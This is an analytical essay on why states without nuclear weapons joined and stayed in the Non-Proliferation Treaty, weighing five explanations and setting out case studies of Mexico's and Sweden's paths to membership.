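# Why states without nuclear weapons joined and stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

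## What the treaty asked, and five explanations for why states agreed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) limits lawful possession of nuclear weapons to five members: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections to check that it keeps this promise. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. It had 191 parties in May 2026, according to *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a reference page from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law. Only one arms control treaty, the ban on chemical weapons, has more, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

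Nearly every government has therefore agreed in writing to forgo nuclear weapons while a few others are allowed to keep them. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Scholars disagree about which of several explanations best accounts for this consent. The question also matters for advanced AI chips, because any lasting arrangement that let some states obtain them freely while limiting others would need similar consent.

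### The terms, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven short articles. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. China qualifies as a nuclear-weapon state because it tested in 1964. India tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did in 1991. Changing the date would take an amendment, which each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block under Article VIII.

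Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Under Article II, the other states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Neither article requires the five to give up their weapons or stop building more. The treaty does not expressly give them a right to possess nuclear weapons, but it prohibits only the other states from having them.

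Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Safeguards are inspections and accounting, carried out by the IAEA, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. But Article III bars every member from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

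Articles IV and VI set out what members without nuclear weapons received in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article V adds a now outdated promise of access to nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, at a low price that excludes research costs. Article VI commits each party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and does not require disarmament itself. During the drafting, Mexico and Sweden had argued for firmer commitments than the superpowers first offered.

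Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and a statement of those events. The article also called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

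### The missing promise of protection

A government that renounces nuclear weapons might reasonably want to know who will help if a nuclear power threatens it, but no article of the treaty covers this. The sponsors addressed it outside the treaty, through UN Security Council *Resolution 255*, adopted on 19 June 1968, shortly before the treaty opened for signature.

The resolution has three operative paragraphs. The Council recognised that nuclear aggression, or the threat of it, against a non-nuclear-weapon state would create a situation in which the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, "would have to act immediately" in accordance with the UN Charter. It welcomed the intention of "certain States" to provide or support immediate assistance to a treaty member that suffered such an attack or threat. It also reaffirmed states' existing right of self-defence.

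Resolution 255 is a security assurance, which is much weaker than an alliance. A nuclear umbrella is an ally's promise to defend a particular state, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and is often backed by troops and joint plans. Resolution 255 commits no named state to any particular act. Help "in accordance with the Charter" would go through the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto, so a nuclear attacker with a permanent seat could block it. Nor did the nuclear powers promise not to use their own weapons against members, a pledge diplomats call a negative security assurance. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) still counted the failure of most nuclear-weapon states to meet the demand for such a pledge among the treaty's internal weaknesses.

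Ten Council members voted for the resolution. Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

### How membership grew

The UN General Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a note to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), an American legal reprint. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, according to the roll call that the IAEA printed. Argentina, Brazil, France, India and Spain were among those that abstained.

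The treaty could enter into force only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. Overheid.nl's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the Dutch government's register of signatures and ratifications, lists 46 deposits by 5 March 1970. The register omits a few members, so the later totals are approximate: 93 by the end of 1975, 130 by the end of 1985 and about 180 by the end of 1995. The most recent accession it lists is Palestine's, in February 2015.

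Much of the growth in membership in the early 1970s came from small and newly independent states. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg all ratified on 2 May 1975, nine days after South Korea, and Japan followed in June 1976. In the first half of the 1990s, the successor states of the Soviet Union joined, as did South Africa (1991), China and France (both 1992), and Argentina, Chile and Algeria (all 1995). Brazil joined in 1998. All five states that abstained on Resolution 255 stayed out for more than twenty years, and India and Pakistan are still out. France had its own arsenal and needed no assurance, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

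Four states have never signed the treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. The first three have nuclear weapons, while South Sudan, independent only since 2011, is not thought to have sought them. The treaty's other members have never agreed whether North Korea fully left. It acceded in December 1985, announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended that decision, and announced withdrawal again in January 2003. Ford describes in the *Fletcher Forum* how officials at treaty conferences kept the country's name plate behind the chair's desk, because either displaying it or throwing it away would have settled the matter.

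### Signing, ratifying and staying

These dates obscure at least three separate decisions. A government that signs announces its intention to join but is not yet bound by the treaty's obligations, and it may sign for the ceremony or to please an ally. Ratification binds the state, usually after its parliament has considered the treaty. Accession has the same effect for a state that never signed. A government stays in the treaty mostly by doing nothing, but staying becomes an active choice whenever a rival tests a bomb or a protecting ally withdraws its forces.

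States sometimes took many years to ratify the treaty after signing it. Ireland signed and ratified on 1 July 1968, while Egypt signed that day but did not ratify until 1981. Kuwait took 21 years and Colombia nearly 18. Such delays do not always mean that a state secretly wanted the bomb, since a state with little at stake may simply not have got around to ratifying. Votes on the treaty were also a poor guide to whether or when a state would join. South Africa voted for it in 1968 and joined 23 years later, while Albania, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it and are all members now.

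A state's reasons for signing the treaty, ratifying it and staying in it can differ. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020), a study of diplomatic records from the 1970s, finds that Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified when they did largely because the United States and Canada changed policy after India's nuclear test of May 1974. All three had signed by early 1970, so the test cannot explain why they signed. Potter reports Maria Rost Rublee's finding that Japan and Egypt, once committed, came to have offices, budgets and officials with an interest in keeping the commitment. A state that joined under pressure may therefore stay after the pressure has gone.

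Joining the treaty is easy to confuse with two other decisions, whether to build a bomb and whether to comply with the treaty. A state may decide not to build a bomb well before it ratifies, as Etel Solingen, a political scientist whose work Potter reviews, found for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons while they were members, according to the same review.

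### What a state gives up

Any explanation has to start from the price. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, offers a small model that makes it explicit. Two rivals each decide whether to arm. Let *z* stand for the intensity of their rivalry and *c* for the cost of building the bomb. A state that arms alone gets *z* − *c* and its unarmed rival gets −*z*. If both arm, each is left with −*c*, and if neither does, each gets zero. The superpowers offer a payment *a* to a state that joins the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* against one that refuses. Joining then pays when

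*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

For a state to join, the reward for joining and the punishment for staying out must together at least equal the bomb's value to that state, minus the expense of building it. Verdier calls this net value, *z*, the cost of compliance and groups states by it. States with low costs join for what the treaty itself offers. States in the middle need something extra from a superpower, such as a security guarantee or a threat. States with very high costs would need more than the superpowers are willing to provide, so they stay outside and suffer for it.

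By the same arithmetic, a state will join for nothing if the bomb would cost more than it was worth, because *c* then exceeds *z* and the right-hand side is negative. Perhaps most members were in this position. Verdier thinks that Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco would have settled for much less than the treaty gave them. Jacques Hymans, whom Potter quotes, attributes the treaty's apparent success mainly to the fact "that few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits." On this view, neither protection nor prestige had much to do with the treaty's large membership.

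This baseline is strong, and statistical work on the order in which states joined lends it some support, but it cannot explain every case. Potter notes that most countries with civilian nuclear programmes also seriously considered military ones at some point. In 1957 American intelligence listed ten leading candidates for the bomb, among them Canada, Japan and Sweden, all of which are now members of the treaty. Early joining does not prove indifference either, since Iraq ratified in 1969 and Iran in February 1970. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, points out that every state gives something up by renouncing nuclear weapons, because no government can foresee its security environment decades ahead. Since the baseline can already account for small states with friendly neighbours, their accession is weak evidence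 for any of the explanations below. Those explanations need to be tested on states that had a dangerous rival and the means to build a bomb.

### Five explanations

**Nuclear umbrella.** A state that a nuclear-armed ally will defend has less need of its own bomb. Verdier contrasts Norway, a NATO member that ruled out nuclear weapons, with Sweden, which was outside the alliance and kept a weapons programme until 1972. According to Verdier, NATO and Soviet-bloc countries in Europe were, with few exceptions, ready to sign and ratify at once. The ratification dates fit this claim for the Soviet allies but much less well for NATO. Canada, Denmark, Norway and Iceland ratified in 1969, but seven other non-nuclear NATO members joined more than five years after the treaty entered into force, including Portugal in 1977 and Turkey in 1980. Solingen doubts the explanation more broadly, because superpower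 commitments did not lead North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan to renounce the bomb, while Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil turned away from it without any guarantee. Potter finds this evidence intriguing but inconclusive.

Diplomats usually describe the treaty as a "grand bargain" in which states renounced nuclear weapons and received two things in return. It helps to consider these separately, because a state can care about one and not the other.

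The *peaceful-use bargain* explanation holds that states gave up nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology. Its weak point is that states could at first get this technology without joining. Under Article III, a state outside the treaty could import a reactor if it accepted safeguards on that plant alone. Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, which controlled the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977, closed this loophole by demanding safeguards on all of a state's nuclear facilities. O'Mahoney reviews two further objections. Swango found no shared understanding in the negotiating record that nuclear assistance was the price of non-proliferation commitments, and Fuhrmann found that members were on average no more likely than other states to receive civilian nuclear help. O'Mahoney disputes the conclusion on the ground that suppliers threatened to cut off states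 that stayed out, though such a threat is not quite a bargain.

The *disarmament bargain* exchanges renunciation for the promise of disarmament in Article VI. Verdier says that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept this promise, and that this has been a grievance at every review conference, which members hold every five years. Verdier's model leaves the bargain out. If disarmament had been the main consideration, one would expect some members to have left by now, but they have complained and stayed. The 2026 review conference ended in deadlock, as those of 2015 and 2022 had, but Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the failure to a single regional dispute, over Iran.

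**Regional reciprocity.** On this explanation, a state gives up the nuclear option because its rivals and neighbours do the same. This does not happen in Verdier's model, where the condition for joining is the same whether or not a rival has joined, because arming brings a state the same advantage in both cases. Reciprocity requires the further assumption that a government fears being the only one without the bomb more than it values being the only one with it. A rival's ratification then has value in itself. Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, argues for a worldwide version, in which states hesitate to forgo nuclear weapons without assurance that others will comply, and join when the treaty looks effective. The register shows at least one suggestive cluster in 1991, when Zambia and Tanzania joined in May, South Africa in July and Zimbabwe in September. Verdier, however, gives American diplomacy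 in South Africa much of the credit for that region.

**Status norm.** Membership may mark a state as responsible and leave those outside under suspicion. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, whose research Potter discusses, date the change in attitudes to 1961, when the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for such a treaty. They argue that states that became independent afterwards saw being non-nuclear as part of good citizenship, while older states still saw armament as their right. Botswana, Mauritius and Malta, all early members, fit this argument, but Tanzania and Zambia, which were just as new, voted against the treaty. Most of the thirteen country studies in a project Potter describes found little evidence that norms alone explained much.

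**Pressure from great powers and suppliers.** States joined because another state used its leverage to make refusing difficult. That leverage might be troops, credit or reactor fuel, and a state without its own nuclear weapons, such as Canada, could also apply it. The difficulty with this explanation is that the pressure was not constant. In February 1969 President Nixon ordered his government not to push other countries to ratify. After India's nuclear test his administration reviewed the policy, and by the end of 1974 Canada was tightening its own export rules. O'Mahoney attributes the ratifications that followed to these changes. Kaplow doubts that American pressure can explain how patterns of joining changed over the whole life of the treaty.

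Each explanation leads to different expectations about who joins first, what the reluctant ask for, and what would drive a member out.

| Explanation | Who joins first | What holdouts ask for | What would make a member leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear umbrella | Allies of a nuclear power | A firmer promise of defence | The ally withdraws its protection, or nobody believes in it any more |
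| Peaceful-use bargain | States that want reactors and cannot supply themselves | Secure fuel and technology, light inspections | Suppliers refuse members, or sell to outsiders on equal terms |
| Disarmament bargain | States that care most about the superpowers' arsenals | A test ban, cuts, dates | Arsenals grow and talks stop |
| Regional reciprocity | Neighbours and rivals, in clusters | The rival's ratification, with inspections | The rival builds a bomb or leaves |
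| Status norm | New states, and states repairing a reputation | Equal standing and a voice | Outsiders win the same respect |
| Pressure | Dependent states, soon after a push | Guaranteed supply or credit, or more time | The dependence ends, or the powerful lose interest |

Some of these explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. A superpower that protects an ally can also threaten to stop, so the umbrella and pressure often come up in the same conversation. The peaceful-use bargain and supplier pressure both predict that states short of uranium will join. They differ over whether the state thinks staying out would mean missing a gain, as under the bargain, or losing fuel it already has, as under pressure. Telling these two apart requires records of what governments said in private and a comparison of when states made their decisions with when supplier policy changed.

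### Domestic politics

Herzog sorts the existing scholarship into five camps: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on the treaty, and domestic politics. The explanations above cover all of these except domestic politics. The nuclear umbrella and regional reciprocity both belong to national security, the two halves of the bargain are benefits that depend on the treaty, and pressure and the status norm each have their own camp.

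Domestic politics mostly complements the other explanations. Members of a government disagree about what a guarantee or a threat is worth, and domestic politics helps explain how they reach a decision. Solingen argues that leaders whose supporters depend on trade and foreign investment are less likely to start weapons programmes, which implies that the same offer of credit would persuade one cabinet but not another. Scott Sagan describes the treaty as a tool for domestic opponents of the bomb. The treaty's skeptics can also use events to make their case. O'Mahoney shows that India's test gave Italian and Japanese hardliners an argument for delaying ratification, while it led Washington and Ottawa to demand ratification.

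Occasionally one leader's judgment seems to have been enough to bring a state into the treaty. Belarus inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991. Potter, who studied its decision to give them up, found that its leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, saw little value in keeping them even if the country could have afforded to. Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist by training, thought the weapons immoral and unnecessary. Belarus joined the treaty in July 1993.

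## Mexico and Sweden, two early members that argued for disarmament

If any governments gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament, Mexico and Sweden are the most likely to have done so. Both belonged to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT alongside smaller states. Both argued there for years that the nuclear powers should accept obligations of their own. Both joined the treaty early, Mexico in January 1969 and Sweden in January 1970. But Mexico had never tried to build a nuclear weapon, while Sweden had prepared to do so for two decades and had solved most of the technical problems.

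### Two non-aligned states in Geneva

The committee began work in March 1962 with eight members from outside the two alliances: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. Sweden owed its seat partly to American worries about a Swedish bomb. According to *スウェーデンと原爆* (Jonter, 2020), a Japanese-language paper by a Stockholm professor who has worked through the Swedish archives, a Swedish diplomat at the UN reported in June 1961 that Washington was considering Sweden for the committee. Washington reportedly thought Sweden would give up nuclear weapons only if it joined disarmament talks and had some hope of results.

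In October 1961 Sweden's foreign minister, Östen Undén, proposed a "non-nuclear club" whose members would promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or store anyone else's. He hoped the club would push the nuclear powers towards a ban on nuclear tests. Many Western governments opposed the idea, but on 4 December 1961 the General Assembly adopted it as Resolution 1664, instructing the UN Secretary-General to find out on what conditions states would make such a promise. Bergenäs, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, counts this resolution among the precursors of the NPT.

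In its own answer to the UN inquiry, in February 1962, Sweden said it would join a nuclear-free area in Europe on two conditions. The area had to be as wide as possible, including the non-nuclear states of central and northern Europe, and the nuclear powers had to agree to stop testing. Sweden was asking for reciprocity from other states in the region and a step toward disarmament from the nuclear powers in return. Gibbons (2021), in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, interprets the inquiry as a whole as a sign that reciprocity was a driving force.

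In November 1965 the eight non-aligned members persuaded the General Assembly to call for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations". Alva Myrdal, the sociologist and diplomat who led Sweden's delegation, wanted the treaty as a package with a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop the spread of weapons first and discuss their own arsenals later. The identical drafts they presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which creates no obligations.

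### What entered Articles IV and VI

Mexico replied in September 1967 with a set of amendments, which its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, presented in Geneva. A State Department telegram records the wording of the proposed Article IV. The superpowers' draft already recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and described helping other countries develop it as another right. Castañeda kept the first right but made the second an obligation, so that members able to contribute to peaceful nuclear development elsewhere would have "the duty" to do so, according to their ability. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a briefing based on declassified American records, adds that Mexico also rewrote Article V to make the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available to states without weapons.

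Much of this survived in the final Article IV, which drops the word "duty" but still provides that members in a position to help "shall also co-operate in contributing" to peaceful nuclear energy. The article also covers equipment and materials, while Castañeda's text mentioned only scientific and technological information.

Mexico had less success with its disarmament article. Castañeda proposed that each nuclear-weapon state should negotiate, in good faith and "with all speed and perseverance", a ban on all tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the elimination of existing stockpiles and of the missiles and aircraft that carry them. The superpowers kept the promise to negotiate in good faith but removed these specific measures. They also extended the promise to every member of the treaty. Article VI binds "each of the Parties", so Mexico has the same formal duty to negotiate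 nuclear disarmament as the United States does.

The superpowers' draft of January 1968 mentioned ending the nuclear arms race and "disarmament" in general. In February, Sweden asked them to add that the arms race should end "at an early date", to specify *nuclear* disarmament, and to let members hold a review conference every five years. All three changes are in the treaty.

The superpowers refused a timetable or any other term that could have shown them to be in breach by a particular date. The treaty mentions a test ban only in the preamble, as an aim that the parties recall, and does not mention halting the production of material for weapons. Gibbons calls Article VI a "watered down" response to the calls for disarmament. In two accounts, the negotiators expected the article to win votes. The briefing on the Mexican amendments finds that the Americans and Soviets accepted Castañeda's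 ideas mainly to build support for the treaty. Jonter and Rosengren (2012) argue in *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* that the disarmament commitments Sweden championed made the treaty less discriminatory and gave other states a further reason to join.

### Mexico's regional ban

By the time Castañeda presented the amendments, Mexico had already promised its neighbours not to acquire nuclear weapons. The idea of a Latin American ban took shape in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. A preparatory commission under Alfonso García Robles, a senior Mexican diplomat, drafted the treaty between March 1965 and February 1967 (Stempel Paris, *El Tratado de Tlatelolco, 20 años después*). The negotiators adopted it unanimously on 12 February 1967, according to a record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1967). It opened for signature two days later at Mexico's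 foreign ministry in Tlatelolco, the Mexico City district it is named after.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco forbids its members to make, test, possess or acquire nuclear weapons. It also forbids them to let anyone else store or deploy them on their territory, which the NPT does not prohibit. Members accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear activities. Nuclear powers that ratify a protocol to the treaty promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members of the zone, a negative security assurance that the NPT lacks. All five nuclear-weapon states had ratified it by 1979.

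García Robles defended the regional ban to other governments on security and financial grounds. According to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, one of his arguments was that without nuclear weapons in the region, Latin American governments would not have to waste resources on a nuclear arms race. Mexico's final aim was general and complete disarmament, and its officials regarded the NPT as a step towards it.

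Mexico gave up almost nothing by joining the NPT. It had no rival with nuclear weapons or close to getting them. Its only nuclear-armed neighbour was the United States, against which a small Mexican arsenal would have been useless and probably dangerous. It had no weapons programme to close and no laboratories or officers with an interest in one, and there was no sign that the public wanted one. By joining the Treaty of Tlatelolco, it had already legally given up everything that Article II of the NPT prohibits.

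Mexico is thus one of the members that gave up little by joining, so its accession is weak evidence for or against any of the five explanations. It does not seem to have made joining conditional on its neighbors doing the same, although the Treaty of Tlatelolco was based on that kind of reciprocity. Mexico joined before Argentina and Brazil, the Latin American states with the most serious nuclear ambitions, which stayed outside the NPT until the 1990s. It also joined before several U.S. allies in the region that took years to ratify.

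### Sweden's weapons programme

Sweden had much more to give up. It belonged to no alliance, lay across the Baltic from the Soviet Union, and relied on armed neutrality. Weeks after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the military asked the Swedish National Defence Research Agency (FOA) to report on atomic weapons (Jonter 2019, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*). A state-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, took charge of civilian nuclear power in 1947. In 1949 it agreed to build reactors and a reprocessing plant that could also supply plutonium for bombs.

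Sweden's combination of civilian and military aims determined its choice of reactor. The country had large deposits of low-grade uranium but expected the United States to put restrictions on any uranium it sold. Sweden therefore chose heavy-water reactors that run on natural uranium. These produce plutonium suitable for weapons if the operators change the fuel often. Planners aimed for about 100 tactical weapons, carried by Swedish-built aircraft such as the Saab Lansen, to use against an invasion.

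FOA, Sweden's defence research institute, concluded in 1955 that Sweden could build a bomb once it had the plutonium. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001), a report for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate based on declassified FOA files, dates Sweden's ability to begin a weapons programme to that year, two years earlier than the usual estimate. Jonter thinks that by 1965 Sweden could have produced a first device within about two years of deciding to. The military's plan for a full programme, made in 1965, allowed five and a half years. Sweden lacked a reprocessing plant, enough heavy water free of foreign inspection, and a finished delivery system.

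It is harder to say whether Sweden could afford the bomb. In 1962 a military study group estimated that 100 weapons would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and the means of delivery, or about 5 percent of the defence budget over ten years. Cole (1996) argues in *Atomic Bombast* that Sweden could not pay for a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear arsenal at once. The study group wanted the weapons and may have underestimated their cost, but its figures suggest that the decision depended more on priorities than on means. The armed services also saw it as a question of priorities. Army and navy leaders feared that most of the nuclear money would go to the air force, and some air force officers feared that they would lose a new fighter to pay for the bomb.

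American policy made the plan still harder. At the end of the 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors cheaper to run than Sweden's heavy-water design. Buyers had to accept inspection and promise not to use the uranium for weapons, so once Sweden intended to load its Marviken reactor with American fuel, the reactor could no longer supply a weapons programme. In January 1963 the Swedish scientist Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether the low price had a political purpose. Seaborg denied it and asked whether Sweden was planning to build nuclear weapons.

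### The fight at home

Until 1954 only a small circle of Swedish politicians, officers and scientists discussed whether Sweden should acquire nuclear weapons. That year the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly asked for them, and the parties had to take a position. The Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals leaned towards it and the Centre Party was undecided. The governing Social Democrats were split. The party's women's federation, under Inga Thorsson, opposed the bomb outright, as did the foreign minister, Östen Undén, who feared that it would invite a preventive Soviet attack.

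Prime Minister Tage Erlander had at first favoured a Swedish bomb. He had studied physics at university and took advice from an old friend, a physics professor. In February 1956 he asked his party's board to postpone the decision until 1958, arguing that too little was known about the technology and that a Swedish bomb would complicate disarmament talks. Thorsson and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström walked out, but the board agreed. The postponement became the policy of "freedom of action", under which the government avoided a decision while scientists kept the option available.

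In July 1958 the Swedish parliament approved research into protection against nuclear weapons but not research aimed at building them. The distinction was partly a cover for weapons research. Jonter's 2001 report finds that FOA, the defence research institute, went beyond the limit at least a few times, for example by commissioning detailed plans for a plutonium factory in 1960. From 1962 the government left the ban out of its instructions to FOA.

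The delay helped the bomb's opponents more than its supporters. In 1958, 21 writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that became the basis of a national campaign. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes favoured nuclear weapons and 36 percent opposed them. By 1965, 17 percent were in favour and 69 percent against. At the end of 1959 a party committee, with the future prime minister Olof Palme as its secretary, agreed to postpone the decision again. The Liberals and the Centre Party accepted this, and only the Conservatives still wanted the bomb.

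Erlander had changed his mind by then, or soon afterwards. In 1961 he told Undén that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable, but he did not tell the public or most of his own party's leaders. The National Security Archive's *INR's Nuclear Watch, 1959-1967* (2016), a collection of American intelligence reports, describes how he kept putting off funding decisions through the mid-1960s despite repeated requests for money from the new supreme commander, Torsten Rapp.

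### Erlander's warning about West Germany

In 1963 Erlander told the Americans that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He said it had no wish to, but that this depended on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped the great powers would end nuclear testing and "put the lid on" further nuclear states, so that his government would never have to decide whether to build the bomb. Verdier, who quotes these remarks from Cole's research, takes them as evidence that the NPT alone was enough to persuade Sweden to give up the bomb.

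Erlander's words support regional reciprocity, as does other evidence from the period. According to a State Department intelligence memorandum, *Sweden Still Faces Question of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons* (Hughes, 1963), Erlander had reportedly promised to acquire nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union put its own into Finland. The 1962 military study group had recommended that Sweden drop its preparations and destroy its plants if states agreed to ban nuclear weapons, and arm itself if they did not.

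But the warning to the Americans came two years after Erlander had privately turned against the bomb, so it was probably at least partly diplomacy, a reminder to Washington that Sweden expected control over Bonn in return for its restraint. Sweden's later actions only partly matched this condition. It signed the NPT on 19 August 1968, fifteen months before West Germany did. It ratified on 9 January 1970, six weeks after the West German signature, so the government may have been waiting for Bonn to commit itself. But Sweden did not wait for West Germany's ratification, which made the promise binding only in 1975.

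### What ended when

Scholars give different dates for the end of the Swedish programme because different parts of it ended at different times.

| Date | What ended | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1958 | Official permission to do research aimed directly at building a bomb | Design and plutonium studies, described as protection research |
| 1966 | Preparations for production, when the government refused FOA's funding request | The official policy of keeping the option open |
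| 1968 | That policy, through a defence bill, followed by signature of the NPT in August | The legal freedom to change course before ratification |
| January 1970 | The legal freedom to build a bomb | FOA's plutonium laboratory |
| 1971–72 | Experimental work with plutonium | Small samples, protection research and the scientists' knowledge |

The most important of these dates is probably 1966, when the government gave FOA 3 million kronor for other research instead of the 6 million it had requested to plan production. Jonter (2001) concludes that this in practice ended the plans, although no minister announced it. American analysts were slower to rule out a Swedish bomb. In March 1967, another intelligence memorandum, *Swedish Decision to Cut Military Spending Causes Defense Review* (Denney 1967), reported that the possibility had become more remote.

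Verdier and Cole both date the end of Sweden's nuclear weapons program to 1972, which is reasonable for the end of laboratory work but too late for the decision to stop. The Stimson Center's summary of Cole's study also gives 1972 as the year Sweden signed the treaty, but Sweden signed in 1968. Cole describes the outcome as more of a moratorium than a permanent ban, because Sweden kept the knowledge needed to start again.

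### Did either state make disarmament a condition?

Mexico asked for more ambitious disarmament goals in the draft treaty, but it rejected proposals to make approval depend on concrete steps towards disarmament, as shown by the Mexican diplomatic documents in the Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*. García Robles (1968), in *Report of the Representative of Mexico*, describes how his delegation then tried to win Latin American support for the draft at the General Assembly. The Latin American states proposed further changes, and the superpowers accepted some of them. Mexico was not holding out for disarmament, since it spent the spring of 1968 collecting votes for a text with no disarmament timetable.

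Sweden's record is more complicated because in 1962 it did set a condition, an end to nuclear testing, which was never met. The 1963 test ban treaty still allowed underground tests, and Swedish officers complained that these would let the Soviet Union perfect the small weapons most likely to threaten Sweden. When the government signed that treaty, it declared that it remained free to acquire a bomb. Yet Sweden had dropped its condition by the time it accepted the NPT five years later, with underground testing still legal.

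Bergenäs reports that Sweden remained sceptical about disarmament throughout the talks, and its negotiators seem to have doubted that the nuclear powers would keep their side of the bargain. For that reason Sweden joined West Germany and Italy in insisting on Article X, the withdrawal clause. It was protecting itself in case the bargain failed rather than making disarmament a condition of joining. Sweden has complained about slow disarmament for more than fifty years but has not withdrawn.

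Mexico and Sweden clearly wanted disarmament and pressed for it in the negotiations, as Mexico did again when members decided on the treaty's extension in 1995. But there is little sign that either saw its own renunciation of nuclear weapons as something it could withhold to get disarmament. Sweden ratified two months after the first American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms opened in November 1969, so a defender of the disarmament bargain could argue that it had waited for them. However, Sweden had already signed the treaty when the talks opened, and it had given up its weapons plans three years before they began.

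### Norms or security?

Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), which includes Sweden among its cases, argues that the treaty, and the shared belief behind it that states should not acquire the bomb, changed how leaders valued nuclear weapons. In her account, a government may follow a norm because it has been persuaded, because it wants to avoid disapproval, or because it is imitating a state it admires.

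Sweden looks most like a case of persuasion. Jonter (2020) argues that Swedish policymakers gradually adopted a norm against nuclear weapons, helped by the founding of the IAEA in 1957, the Irish resolution of 1961 and the disarmament talks in Geneva. They saw nuclear weapons as protection in the 1950s, but as a threat to Sweden's survival by the late 1960s. Sweden also had Undén, Thorsson, Myrdal and a large popular movement to carry the norm into policy. This account partly answers a common complaint, reported by Potter, that scholars who rely on norms rarely explain how, when and why those norms influenced a decision.

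Swedish public opinion had turned against nuclear weapons by 1965, and the weapons programme had effectively ended in 1966, before the superpowers had produced a joint draft of the treaty. The status of NPT membership therefore cannot have caused either change. It may still help explain why Sweden joined so promptly and later became one of the treaty's most active supporters. Disarmament had become part of Sweden's standing in the world, and Sweden's Myrdal and Mexico's García Robles shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982.

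Swedish leaders also gave reasons that were largely about security. Undén's main objection was that a Swedish bomb would attract a Soviet attack. According to Cole, Soviet officials had warned Sweden that there was no such thing as a "neutral" nuclear deterrent, and its leaders concluded that nuclear weapons would make the country a more likely target. Erlander changed his mind in 1961 for a similar reason. In Verdier's model, this means that *z*, the value of being armed, was much lower than Swedish officers had assumed. Norms and security are hard to separate here because the new belief was about what would keep Sweden safe.

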